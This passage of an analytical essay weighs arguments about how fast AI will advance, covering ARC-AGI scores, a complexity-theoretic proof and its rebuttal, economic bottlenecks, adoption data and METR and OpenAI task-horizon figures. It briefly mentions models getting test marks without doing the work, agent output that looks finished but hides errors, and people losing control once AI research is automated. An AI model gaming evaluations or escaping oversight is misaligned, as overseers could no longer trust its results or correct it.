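If two chess players are equally skilled, but one has played a hundred games and the other a hundred million, the first is far more intelligent on this measure.

To test this, Chollet designed puzzles that need little knowledge. Each puzzle in the first version, now called ARC-AGI-1, shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. ARC-AGI-2 kept the format and made the rules harder to combine. ARC-AGI-3 replaced the grids with turn-based games that come without instructions, so the player has to explore, work out the goal and plan. AI systems at first scored very low on each version.

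| Test | Released | Early AI score | Later AI score |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | 2019 | about 20% (winner of a 2020 contest) | 87.5% (OpenAI's o3, December 2024) |
| ARC-AGI-2 | March 2025 | under 5% | 84.6% (Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, February 2026) |
| ARC-AGI-3 | March 2026 | under 1% | 62.7% or 99.9%, depending on the set-up (GPT-6 Astra, September 2026) |

The first test lasted five years, the second less than one and the third about five months. The o3 result did not settle the argument with Chollet, because OpenAI had trained the model on many of the public example puzzles and used a great deal of computing power on each answer. In a 2024 interview, which Afifi-Sabet revisits in *Quote of the day by ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet*, Chollet had said that OpenAI set back progress towards AGI by five to ten years by drawing money and attention to language models.

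Astra's two scores come from the same model in different harnesses. It scored 62.7% in ARC Prize's Standard harness, where it carries forward only the notes it writes, and 99.9% in the Provider Adapter harness, which also preserves its hidden reasoning between turns and condenses long conversations. Memory made more difference than extra reasoning. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* notes that Astra with its reasoning setting at "none" scored 96.7% in the adapter, 34 points more than at full effort in the Standard harness.

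OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* says the model "saturates" ARC-AGI-3. The fair comparison with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, is on the Standard harness, where Astra scored 62.7% and Sol 7.8%. Sol also improved with help, tripling its score in July when OpenAI retained its reasoning and condensed its conversations (*How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark*, 2026). Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* claims an even larger gain for Claude Opus 5, from an official 30.16% to 99.95%, but that is a vendor's figure for its own software.

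Which of Astra's scores matters more depends on the question. ARC Prize uses the Standard harness to compare models on equal terms and thinks a future AGI should be able to solve the games with it. But people remember their earlier reasoning while they play, so the adapter is closer to how humans play in that respect. The adapter is also relevant to LeCun's first premise. Persistent memory does seem important, but engineers supplied enough of it for these games without replacing the language model.

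Astra's efficiency is the more awkward result for Chollet. ARC Prize had tested about 500 members of the public and recorded the median number of actions among those who finished each level. In the adapter, Astra needed fewer actions than this median on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected efficiency to continue to separate people from AI, and says that it did not. But the comparison counts only actions taken during the game, while Chollet's definition of intelligence also takes into account whatever Astra practised in training.

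ARC Prize calls Astra "meaningful progress towards generalization" but does not claim that it is AGI. It defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can, and said when it launched ARC-AGI-3 that a perfect score would not prove this. The games have fixed rules and definite goals, which the real world often lacks. Chollet says he will accept that AGI has arrived when nobody can design tasks that are easy for ordinary people and hard for AI. AI caught up faster on each successive test of the three, so that point no longer looks remote, at least for puzzles on a screen.

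### A proof that learning human behaviour is intractable

The other arguments rest on evidence that could change with the next model. Van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024), in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, offer a theorem instead. They imagine an engineer with perfect data on what people do in different situations, and with any learning method, present or future. The engineer has to find a program *A*, no longer than some fixed limit, whose responses are human-like slightly more often than chance:

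Pr[*A*(*s*) ∈ *B*ₛ] ≥ |*B*ₛ| / |*B*| + *ε*(*n*)

Here *s* is a situation that takes up to *n* bits to describe, *B* is the set of all possible responses and *B*ₛ is the set of those a person might give. If 10 of 1,000 possible responses are human-like, guessing succeeds 1% of the time, and the program only has to beat 1% by a margin *ε*(*n*) that does not shrink too quickly as situations become more complex. The method does not have to find such a program every time. According to the theorem, no method can meet these requirements in a feasible amount of time once situations are complex enough.

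The proof works by contradiction, using a problem known to be intractable under standard assumptions in computer science. A solver receives sample inputs, each labelled 0 or 1. It is guaranteed that either a short, fast program predicts every label perfectly or no short program does noticeably better than a coin toss, and the solver must determine which is true.

If the engineer had a fast method for learning human-like behaviour, the solver could give it the labelled samples, with the inputs as situations and the labels as behaviour, and then test the resulting program on fresh samples. The first case would hold if the program beat chance, and the second if repeated attempts never did. This would solve the intractable problem quickly, so the fast method cannot exist. Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that any system built in the next few decades will be at best a "decoy", which careful testing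 would show is not human-like.

*Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* (Guerzhoy, 2024) identifies a gap between the theorem and this conclusion. The proof assumes a method that can learn from any data a computer can efficiently generate, including data scrambled by a cryptographic function. Human behaviour is only one source of data, and it is highly structured. For example, someone predicting chess moves can rule out every illegal move in advance. A proof that no method can learn from all such data therefore doesn't rule out a method that can learn from human behaviour.

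Guerzhoy illustrates the mistake with ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. If we replace "human behaviour" with "ImageNet labels" in the proof, the same mathematics seems to show that machines cannot learn to classify the photographs, but they learned to do so in 2012. The neural networks succeeded partly because they had a suitable inductive bias, a built-in tendency to find some patterns more easily than others. To repair the proof, its defenders would have to describe human behaviour precisely in mathematical terms and show that no suitable bias makes it learnable. Guerzhoy does not claim to have proved that learning can produce AGI.

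His objection seems decisive against the published proof. Even a repaired proof would apply only to machines that behave like people, and a machine can surpass people without resembling them. Chess programs have outplayed people for decades, and a proof checker can reward a correct proof that no human would have written. A learned system whose behaviour stayed human-like under rigorous tests in complex situations would be strong evidence against the claim about decoys. Van Rooij and colleagues make such evidence hard to establish, however, because they hold that anyone who finds an AI very human-like has not tested it critically enough.

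### Allen and Greaves on understanding the brain

An older argument held that slow progress in neuroscience would limit AI. *The Singularity Isn't Near* (2011), by the Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and the computer scientist Mark Greaves, answered the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who expected a singularity, a transformation driven by superhuman machines, by 2045. Allen and Greaves argued that faster computers would not be enough, because software with human-level intelligence would require a detailed scientific understanding of how the mind works. They also described a "complexity brake": such understanding becomes harder to gain as it deepens, because each discovery reveals more detail to explain. They expected people still to be wondering at the end of the century whether the singularity was near.

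Kurzweil replied that the brain's design could not be as complicated as they feared, because the genome that specifies it compresses to about 50 million bytes. Later events suggest a simpler answer, which is that AI may not need a detailed theory of the brain. Developers built systems that prove major theorems without one, by adjusting the systems' parameters until the results improved. The premise that software must wait for neuroscience has therefore failed in mathematics, and a human-level system built the same way would refute it entirely. The complexity brake may still slow other research, including AI research.

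### Which sceptical predictions failed

Sceptics have done worst when they predicted that AI would fail at a particular task. On a podcast in January 2022, LeCun gave the example that an object on a table moves when you push the table. He thought no text explained this, so even a "GPT-5000" trained on text would never learn it. Language models were answering such questions correctly within about a year. He also said, in an interview covered in Xataka's *El gran baño de realidad de Yann LeCun*, that a language model retrieves what it has stored and does not invent new solutions. The 2026 results in mathematics contradict this, even though mathematicians directed the work, because there was no published solution to retrieve. Forecasters with good records have also underestimated AI. Williams notes that in a 2022 tournament superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of a gold-medal score at the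 International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and it achieved one in July 2025.

Marcus's best-known prediction was the title of his March 2022 essay, *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall*. Between March 2023 and March 2026, the longest time horizon METR measured grew from minutes to many hours. Marcus can answer that the companies got past the wall by building hybrids, as he had advised. Harnesses explain part of the progress, but the ARC-AGI-3 score rose eightfold between Sol and Astra, which both used the same Standard harness.

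Marcus was right about GPT-5. Many people expected it to be AGI, but when it was released in August 2025 it plainly was not. In *GPT-5 overdue overhyped and underwhelming*, he quotes messages from readers who had once mocked him and now conceded the point. His broader claim, that adding data and chips would not be enough to produce AGI, has also held so far. In *The most underreported and important story in AI right now* (2025), he estimated that around half a trillion dollars had been invested in the idea that it would be enough. But AI companies have since relied heavily on reinforcement learning and harnesses as well, so nobody knows how far scaling alone would have gone.

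## The case that AI will keep advancing, but slowly enough to adapt to

Some people accept that AI will keep improving, perhaps until it surpasses humans in many fields. They doubt only that this will lead to a sudden leap in AI itself or in the world around it. Unlike sceptics who name something AI will never do, they don't risk being wrong within a year.

Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist, and Sayash Kapoor named this view in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University in April 2025. The word "normal" is slightly misleading, because they also apply it to electricity and the internet. They mean that AI is a tool people can and should keep control of, and that it will change the economy over decades, as earlier inventions did. The political scientist Yascha Mounk, in *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn't All That Revolutionary*,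 sympathized, recalling that in 2017 he heard someone now famous in Silicon Valley promise that robots would be building skyscrapers within eighteen months. But he objected that a change as large as electricity still seems abnormal. Narayanan doesn't dispute the size of the change, though he rejects the idea that it could happen in a year or two.

### From a better model to a changed economy

Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish three stages, each with its own speed limit: the invention of AI methods, the development of products that use them, and the spread of those products through society. In a July keynote to machine-learning researchers, *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), Narayanan split the third stage into early adoption and adaptation, using programming as his example. The models are improving rapidly, and companies have built them into coding agents. Early users first let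 the agents write software with little supervision, found that this worked badly for serious products, and developed more careful methods. Adaptation, in which whole organizations and industries reorganize around the technology, has barely begun even in programming, and Narayanan thinks it takes decades.

His main evidence is the history of electricity. A steam-powered factory had one large engine that drove every machine through gears and belts. When electricity arrived, owners tried replacing the steam engine with an electric one and gained little. The large gains came once they understood that electric power could go wherever they needed it, which let them lay out the factory around an assembly line. This took 40 years and required changes in training, hiring and labour law. AI might take less time because, unlike an electric motor, it can help a company plan its own reorganization, though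 it cannot make staff, customers and regulators agree to the plan.

Adoption is slowest where mistakes are dangerous. Narayanan and Kapoor had earlier collected about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about individuals, such as predicting who will commit a crime. Most still relied on decades-old statistical techniques. One reason for caution is that complex models can fail in ways that testing misses. The medical software company Epic built a tool to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, that did well in internal tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, so the test data partly revealed the answer.

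Danger also slows down learning. AlphaZero, a program that taught itself chess, surpassed every human within hours because it could lose millions of games against itself without harming anyone. Self-driving cars improved through a similar loop, in which better software allowed more driving and more driving produced better data. But this took over two decades because each step had to be safe enough for real roads. AI Futures Project's *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology* replies that teenagers learn to drive in a few months, so nothing about driving requires decades. LeCun uses the same fact to argue that language models lack something essential, while the AI Futures Project concludes that future systems could learn from much less data. The example shows that faster learning is possible, but not that developers are close to achieving it.

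### How one slow step limits the whole

Suppose a project takes ten days, and AI can do five days' worth of the work. Even if AI does its part instantly, the project still takes five days. Infinite speed in half of the process only doubles the speed of the whole. In general, if AI does a share *p* of the work *s* times faster, the whole process speeds up by a factor of

1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*)

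Computer engineers call this Amdahl's law.

| Share of the work that AI speeds up | Overall speed-up if AI is 10 times faster | Overall speed-up if AI is infinitely fast |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 10 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 100 |

The last column supports both sides. Even a small remainder of human work limits progress, but shrinking that remainder from 10% to 1% raises the limit tenfold. Anyone making the bottleneck argument therefore has to explain why a substantial share of the work will stay slow. In a note from September, Narayanan suggests that AI will take over whatever people understand well enough to specify as a task, while people do the essential but hard-to-define work in between. He predicts that even fully automating the tasks in most intellectual jobs would cause no sudden break.

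The formula also holds only if the slow steps stay the same, and they often change. Most drugs that enter clinical trials fail, for instance, so an AI system that chose better candidates would save years of trials without making any single trial faster. A company can also run many projects at once, which produces more results even if each one takes just as long.

### Economic growth and the cost of computing

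Tyler Cowen, an economist at George Mason University, applied this reasoning to the whole economy in *Why I think AI take-off is relatively slow* (2025). If AI produced ten times as many good ideas for drugs, the supply of new medicines would depend on how fast regulators could approve them. Cowen also expects the slow parts of the economy to grow in importance. When some goods become cheaper, people tend to spend a larger share of their income on things that haven't, such as health care and education, and he thinks these sectors will adopt AI slowly. He guessed that AI would add about half a percentage point a year to economic growth, which after 40 years would make the economy about a fifth larger than it would have been without AI.

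Tamay Besiroglu and Ege Erdil, who founded Mechanize, a company that aims to automate work, expect a larger change than Cowen does. In a 2025 interview they compared talk of an intelligence explosion to calling the Industrial Revolution a "horsepower explosion". Engines mattered, but so did the changes in farming, transport and finance that accompanied them. They expect AI to transform the economy through wide use in many industries rather than through the burst of research in a few laboratories described in *AI 2027*. In a 2023 paper on explosive growth, they found it plausible that AI able to replace human labour broadly could make the economy grow about ten times faster, though they thought high confidence in this was unwarranted.

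AI research may have bottlenecks of its own. The economics writer Noah Smith, in *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, describes work by the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas. They found that AI progress had accelerated but that each unit of progress had become more expensive, and concluded that new ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find. If so, AI researchers would have to become more productive just to maintain the present pace.

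Computing power is another possible limit. Developers have increased it largely by spending more, and the philosopher Toby Ord argues that this growth must slow, noticeably so from 2027. If a country spent 2% of its income on computing for AI and doubled that share every year, it would be spending 64% after five years and more than its entire income after six. Well before then, investors would want returns that justified the next doubling. Slower growth in spending would remove one of the main causes of the trend that forecasters extend into the future, but progress would continue, because chips would still improve and researchers would still find ways to do more with the same chips.

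### Whether "superintelligence" is a useful measure

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that the usual concept of superintelligence is incoherent because intelligence is not a single quantity on which we can rank a mouse, a person and a future machine. They think the important question is how much power a system has, meaning how much it can change its surroundings. People have gained most of their power from technology, so the right comparison for an AI system may be a person with good tools rather than a person alone.

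The AI Futures Project answers with a joke from *On the Impossibility of Supersized Machines* (2017), a mostly unserious paper by Ben Garfinkel and colleagues. Size is not a single quantity either, since a long thin snake is larger than a person in one way and smaller in another. But a jumbo jet is still larger than a person. The psychologist Steven Pinker had argued that every intelligent system is good at some problems and not at others. Alexander similarly replies, in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, that GPT-6 is plainly more intelligent than GPT-3, and that his argument relies only on this everyday sense of "intelligent".

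Alexander seems right that a concept can be useful even if its boundaries are unclear. But Pinker had also said that a system can learn some facts about the world only through observation and experiment, and better definitions do not make experiments faster. A machine far more intelligent than any biologist might still have to wait for cells to grow.

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *The mistake of conflating intelligence*, writes that people become powerful mainly by having the authority and trust to get many others to work with them. A president governs because millions of people consider the government legitimate, not because he is the country's best strategist. Patel still expects superintelligence by 2030. Someone can accept that intelligence and power are different and still expect machines to become more intelligent than us soon. The next question would then be how much authority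 people will give them.

Narayanan and Kapoor also suggest that AI will far surpass people mainly in simple games such as chess, where there are few sources of error, and that the best humans are already close to the limit in most other fields. The 2026 results in mathematics count against this, because mathematics is not a simple game. But mathematics, like chess, has exact rules, so their suggestion could still hold for fields without them, such as negotiation or politics.

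### Williams's responsible scepticism

Dan Williams, a philosopher at the University of Sussex, defends the slow view more cautiously. In his view, responsible sceptics don't dismiss AI as fancy autocomplete, deny abilities that it has or will clearly soon have, or confidently predict that it is about to hit a wall. They also don't assume that the human mind contains something mysterious that no machine could reproduce. Williams counts Narayanan, Pinker, Cowen, Besiroglu and Erdil among these sceptics.

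Even before considering the evidence about AI, he is doubtful because extraordinary events are rare. The people he criticizes predict the largest and fastest transformation in history within a few years, so he thinks their claim needs extraordinary evidence. A low starting estimate is a reason to demand a lot from the evidence, but not to ignore it. For example, someone who starts by giving the claim a 1% chance, and then finds evidence that is 20 times likelier if the claim is true than if it is false, should raise the chance to about 17%.

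Williams's more specific doubts are about speed and scale rather than direction, and he doesn't consider any of them decisive. He concludes that sceptics must allow that they could be wrong, and that this possibility should weigh heavily in society's decisions. In *Dan Williams on Why AI (Probably) Won't Kill Us*, an interview with Mounk, he said that AI would bring a revolution at least as large as the industrial one, in much less time. Anyone who agrees has reason to worry, since the Industrial Revolution was hard on many who lived through it, even though it took generations.

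### How quickly people and firms are adopting AI

If the slow view is right, adoption should lag well behind what AI can do, and the effect on output should lag behind adoption. Both have been true so far. Narayanan and Kapoor cite an August 2024 survey in which 40% of American adults used generative AI, the kind that produces text or images, but most used it so rarely that it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. Adoption was faster than for personal computers, which reached 20% of people in three years, but a computer cost far more than a free chatbot account.

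More recent figures show AI use growing gradually among firms. In the US Census Bureau's survey, the share of firms using AI rose from 18% in November 2025 to 22% in July 2026. At that rate, half of all firms would be using it by early 2031. The rate may well change, because new technologies often spread slowly at first and then faster. This measure also counts small and large firms equally, and does not distinguish a firm that drafts an occasional email with AI from one that depends on it for most of its work.

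Large companies have moved faster, but with little sign of it in their profits. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* found that 40% of firms with more than $1 billion in revenue were expanding their use of AI agents, up from 27% a year earlier. The share of firms reporting any effect on profit before interest and tax stayed at 37%. Narayanan would expect this of companies that have bought the tools but not yet reorganized. We might also see this if AI were working well, because competitors that all become more efficient may have to pass the savings on to customers.

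The most direct evidence for bottlenecks comes from programming. The economists Demirer, Musolff and Yang, whose work MIT Sloan described in September, found that AI had raised coding activity by as much as 180% but software releases by only 30%. If both figures applied to the same developers, the formula above would imply that writing code is roughly a third of the work behind a release. Downloads did not keep pace with releases. People may not want 30% more software, and coding agents can't remove that bottleneck.

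In *What will more intelligence actually do for us?*, published in July, Smith wrote that AGI was "certainly here" and that the world remained much the same. Productivity was growing fairly well but not remarkably, and slightly more Americans worked as long-haul truckers than a decade earlier. He described two possible explanations. Friction from regulation and poor governance may be holding AI back, or each increase in intelligence may add less than the one before. Society can remove friction, and growth might then jump, but if intelligence has diminishing returns, even a superintelligence would change less than people hope or fear.

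### Why slow adoption may not matter

The AI Futures Project thinks Narayanan and Kapoor focus too much on cautious institutions. A hospital may spend years deciding whether to buy a sepsis predictor, while its doctors ask ChatGPT about their patients without consulting anyone. The group cites a study in which 76% of doctors had used ChatGPT for clinical decisions. Developers can also be careless. In July 2025 the chatbot Grok called itself "MechaHitler" after an update, and millions of people kept using it. These examples show that adoption can bypass official channels, but they are weak evidence of how much work AI does, since a doctor who asked it one question in a year would count towards the 76%.

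Spending is better evidence, because people rarely keep paying for something they don't use. The AI Futures Project notes that user spending on AI is growing at a historically fast rate, and Williams calls AI perhaps the fastest-growing industry in history. But if the industry started from almost nothing, its revenue could grow rapidly and still have little effect on the economy as a whole.

The group's most important reply is that AI companies have expert staff, few regulations to satisfy and strong reasons to move quickly. The scenario in *AI 2027* depends mainly on these companies using their own models for research. If that research speeds up enough, the resulting systems might help remove obstacles elsewhere, for example by persuading officials to loosen regulations. Narayanan and Kapoor expect the automation of research to increase gradually, with no single breakthrough. The AI Futures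 Project agrees that there will be no single breakthrough, but points out that exponential growth is gradual too and can still become dangerously fast.

Narayanan has two answers. The simpler one, from *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, is that many limits on AI's power lie outside the AI, so a system cannot remove them by improving its own design. The other is that research may not speed up as much as the automation figures suggest. In his September note on Anthropic's figures for the share of its research that Claude leads, he pointed out that some software teams already have AI write nearly all their code. They ship products only moderately faster, and it is unclear whether users are better off. He also worries that researchers who rely on similar models will end up with similar ideas.

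Some people who work closely with the models take a middle position. In *I expect rapid progress but not towards general superintelligence*, Lambert (2026) fully expects AI to be superhuman within a few years at the engineering needed to train models on thousands of chips. He thinks this will make experiments much easier but won't dramatically change the nature of the models. The question for him is whether better engineering leads to better ideas. Patel thinks AI research resembles mathematics, where persistence and a great many attempts turned out to achieve a lot. But in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) grants that present models lack basic learning abilities and that this limits their productivity at work.

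The data from inside the companies do not yet settle this. METR's estimate of faster progress at Anthropic supports Patel's view, while Naam, in *The Real World vs the Graphs*, finds that AI reliably completes only short tasks in real research at OpenAI and Google. Narayanan claims only that his framework holds "unless and until" something such as recursive self-improvement breaks the pattern. He thinks people could lose control once the research loop is fully automated, and would rather regulate that than the amount of computing power a developer uses. Slow adoption elsewhere would give little protection against such a loop, because a company can use an unreleased model to develop its successor while hospitals are still deciding whether to buy the previous version.

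## Whether test scores carry over to real work

How much AI can speed up its own development depends on how well it does the work developers give it. METR's tests suggest the best models can complete tasks that would take a person many hours. Yet by one calculation, the models at OpenAI and Google are reliable only on tasks that would take an employee a few minutes. The difference matters because forecasters who expect superhuman AI soon mostly extend the trend in test results.

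### Why tests favour checkable work

Test designers prefer tasks that a program can mark, because they may have to mark thousands of attempts. Developers prefer the same kind of task for reinforcement learning, so a typical test samples the part of a job that training improves most. Suppose that half of a job is easy to check and half is not, and that a model succeeds at 90% of the first half and 30% of the second. The model would score 90% on a test built from the checkable half, though it can do only 60% of the job. If more training raises only the 90%, to 99%, failures on the test fall from 10% to 1%, while failures on the job fall from 40% to about 36%.

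*AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, October 2025) described striking gains in subjects with easily verified answers. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from experts in over 100 fields, the best score had risen from about 5% to about 25% since the start of 2025. The paper also warned that developers sometimes optimize models for tests in ways that don't carry over smoothly to real uses. This can happen without cheating if a developer trains a model on many tasks that are more like the test than like real work.

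Whoever writes a test task does part of the work in advance, by deciding what needs doing and fixing the goals before the model starts. Lee notes that in real workplaces it is sometimes unclear what needs doing, and goals may change during a project. Witkin quotes other differences that METR lists between its own tasks and real work, including that few of the tasks require careful use of a limited resource.

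A model that scores higher on tests is usually better at real work too, so tests can rank models fairly well. They are worse at showing how much work each model can do. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Bloom, Broadley and colleagues, 2025) described the real-world meaning of test scores as unclear. METR devised the time horizon to express a model's ability in human working time, which is easier to interpret than a percentage, but the result still depends on which tasks METR chooses.

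### METR's update of November 2026

METR changed that choice in the update by Kinniment and colleagues on 20 November. The newest models had been failing too few of the 228 tasks in its January suite. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarizes an article in MIT Technology Review, reports that the update adds tasks estimated to take people far longer and tasks that are more open-ended. METR found that some abilities are still improving exponentially.

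Human times are harder to measure for longer tasks, because METR would have to pay skilled people for days or weeks to attempt each one. For the tasks it has measured, METR used the average time of the people who succeeded. ErnestScribbler points out that this ignores everyone who tried and failed, so the recorded times are probably too short. Accounting for the failures raises the models' horizons by 28–47%. This flaw makes AI look weaker than it is, but where METR only estimated the human times, they could be too long or too short.

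METR also gave the models work that depends on judgment. In one task, the models designed new evaluations of AI, and METR's researchers scored the designs. According to Newsroom America, the staff considered none of them useful. In another, the models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. METR had already used a dataset of rated conceptual arguments in September, when it tested Claude Opus 5.5 before its release (METR, 2026). That evaluation also included a version of a contest to train a small language model, in which the fastest time wins. But if human ratings set the standard for the arguments, a model loses marks whenever it disagrees with the raters, even if it is right.

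The failure at designing evaluations is easier to interpret, because METR needs good evaluations and its staff know what they would use. But a verdict of "not useful" doesn't distinguish a near miss from nonsense. In its graded assessments, METR describes newer models such as Opus 5.5 as "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, up from "clearly below the bar" a year ago. That bar is presumably lower than the standard for a design its staff would use, since otherwise the two findings would conflict.

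Two verbal grades a year apart are too few to calculate a doubling time. Matt Putz, one of the update's co-authors, expects trends on hard-to-verify tasks to remain difficult to establish. Kapoor welcomed the more creative tasks, wasn't surprised that models fall short on them, and said much more work was needed. The models seem to be getting better at this kind of judgment, but nobody can yet say whether they are improving as fast as on the coding tasks.

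### Success on real tasks at OpenAI and Google

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) gives the most detailed figures on real work. The company used an AI agent to classify whether its coding agents had done what researchers asked. It left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain and sorted the rest by how long a person would need to do them. Success rates had generally risen since January, but people had stepped in at least once during more than half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour group.

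The November edition, OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, gives the share of tasks that agents complete on their own. Between March and October, that share rose from 23% to 46% for tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. It also varied widely by type of work. The table adds figures from TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* and a Russian article, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026).

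| Type of work at OpenAI | Success rate of agents |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Communication | 69% |
| Analysis | 58% |
| Building research infrastructure | 43% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments for training and evaluation | 29% |
| Writing code to run and serve finished models | 25% |

Ease of checking doesn't fully explain the order of this table, since it alone would put code near the top and communication near the bottom. Code for serving models has to run fast and fit into a large existing system, which may explain why agents find it hard. The order may also partly reflect how strict the grading is, because a summary with a subtle mistake may pass, while a program that crashes has plainly failed. TechRadar reports that agents need close supervision because work that looks finished can contain errors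 that take people a lot of effort to correct. Some of the higher rates could therefore be inflated.

Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that part of the rise since March may reflect changes in which tasks researchers delegate, rather than better models. Suppose a team gives its agents equal numbers of monitoring tasks and serving-code tasks, and the agents succeed at 79% and 25% of them, respectively. The overall rate is 52%. If the team responds by making four-fifths of the tasks monitoring, the rate rises to 68% even though the agents haven't improved. Researchers who trust a new model may also give it harder problems, in which case the rate would understate the improvement.

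Google DeepMind published a similar chart when it released Gemini 4 Argon, but the chart covers only one period, so it shows no trend. Ramez Naam, a technology writer and investor, infers from it that Google's models succeed 80% of the time at tasks that take a person about nine minutes.

### Naam's comparison

Naam compared these figures with the horizons that test scores would predict. He calculated an 80% horizon of 16 minutes for OpenAI. This is higher than OpenAI's own data imply, because he allowed for failures that may not be the model's fault, such as ambiguous or impossible requests and errors in its tools.

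METR has not published horizons for the newest models, so Naam estimated them from the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. Among the models METR has measured, the 80% horizon roughly doubles with every five points on the index. Claude Mythos Preview's was about four hours. By this method, the test-based horizon is nearly nine hours for OpenAI's models, 33 times as long as their horizon on real work, and about six hours for Google's, 41 times as long. Naam adds that the scenario in *AI 2027* overestimates the length of real tasks by a factor of more than 100.

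Naam's adjustment for failures that aren't the model's fault is probably a bigger weakness in this comparison than the extrapolation from test scores. Nobody knows how common such failures are, and an 80% horizon is extremely sensitive to them. An error of five points in the index would double or halve the predicted horizon, but the gap would still be at least sixteenfold.

If *β* = 1 in METR's formula, a model with a 50% horizon of two hours on possible tasks has an 80% horizon of 30 minutes. If 10% of all requests are ones that nobody could complete, the measured 80% horizon falls to 15 minutes, and if 15% are, it falls to seven and a half. At 20%, the model has no 80% horizon, because its success rate stays below 80% even on the shortest tasks. The measured 50% horizon falls much less, to 72 minutes. Naam says the uncertainty in his adjustment doesn't change any of his overall conclusions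 much. That may be true of his conclusion that real horizons are much shorter than test scores imply, but the size of the gap could change considerably.

Describing the result in minutes also depends on using an 80% success rate as the standard. OpenAI's agents now complete almost half of tasks that take two to four hours, so their 50% horizon must be around two hours. We can roughly calculate both horizons from METR's curve and the two published success rates by placing each rate at the geometric midpoint of its range, 2.8 and 5.7 hours.

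| | March 2026 | October 2026 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% | |
| Success on tasks of 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% | |
| Implied 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes | about 5 months |
| Implied 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | about a year and a half |

The October value at 80% happens to match Naam's, although this calculation includes no adjustment for impossible requests. The value is also sensitive to small changes in the data, because it is extrapolated from tasks of several hours to tasks of a few minutes. If the October success rate on the longer tasks had been 33% instead of 35%, the curve would have been steeper and the implied 80% horizon would have risen to 24 minutes, despite the worse result. Success rates on short tasks would be a much better basis for an 80% figure.

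Which horizon matters depends on how much harm a failure does. A researcher who can see at once that an agent has failed loses little by trying again, so an agent that succeeds half the time may be very useful. If errors stay hidden, even an 80% success rate may be too low. OpenAI's researchers evidently find the agents useful. In a poll described by Infobae, 27 of 28 said they would rather work with the latest internal model than with a mid-career engineer and a model from 2024. The choice was hypothetical, and people can overestimate how much a tool helps them, but the preference would be strange if the agents could handle only tasks of a few minutes.

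### Why the two measurements differ

METR and OpenAI may mean different things by a one-hour task. METR uses the time a generally skilled programmer needs. An expert in the field can often finish much sooner, up to ten times faster according to an estimate Naam cites. If OpenAI's estimates assume a researcher who already knows the code, a task that METR would count as ten hours could appear in OpenAI's data as one. Dividing Naam's gaps of 33 and 41 by ten reduces them to about three and four, close to Redwood Research's estimate that horizons on ordinary company work are two to three times shorter than METR's. But tenfold is the upper end, and if experts are typically three times faster, the remaining gaps of about 11 and 14 must have other causes.

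One of those causes is unclear instructions. For its January suite, METR removed 15 tasks and updated 53, generally because the description was unclear, the scoring had errors or a model could easily get the marks without doing the work. Nobody revises a request that a busy researcher types to an agent, and it may depend on a conversation the agent never saw. But a good human colleague given the same request would ask what it meant, so some of these failures are the model's, and Naam's adjustment may remove too many of them.

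The two sets of tasks also differ because researchers choose which work to delegate and have no reason to record what they keep. METR gives every model the same tasks, including ones it will certainly fail. If researchers keep the hardest work, OpenAI's figures overstate the models' true horizon across everything a researcher does. If they keep quick, easy jobs that would take longer to explain than to do, the figures understate it. According to Newsroom America, OpenAI found that its models do worse on employees' real tasks than on METR's original suite, and people disagree about how to interpret this.

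### A constant gap or a growing one

Suppose that real horizons are always 33 times shorter than test horizons. Real work is then about five doublings behind, since 33 is about 2⁵. Real horizons would reach today's test horizons in 18 months at 3.6 months per doubling, the pace since 2024 on METR's earlier tasks, or in just under three years at seven months per doubling. Naam accepts that exponential growth would make up even a hundredfold gap in seven doublings. If the gap stays constant, a forecaster who trusts METR's trend only has to make the predicted date a year or two later at the faster pace.

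If horizons on real work also grow more slowly, the delay keeps getting longer. The next table shows when each horizon would reach a working year of 2,000 hours, starting from the October values calculated above.

| Horizon on OpenAI's real tasks | Doubling time | Reaches 2,000 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 50%, from 2 hours 13 minutes | 3.6 months | autumn 2029 |
| 50%, from 2 hours 13 minutes | 5 months | late 2030 |
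| 50%, from 2 hours 13 minutes | 7 months | mid-2032 |
| 80%, from 16 minutes | 3.6 months | summer 2030 |
| 80%, from 16 minutes | about a year and a half | around 2046 |

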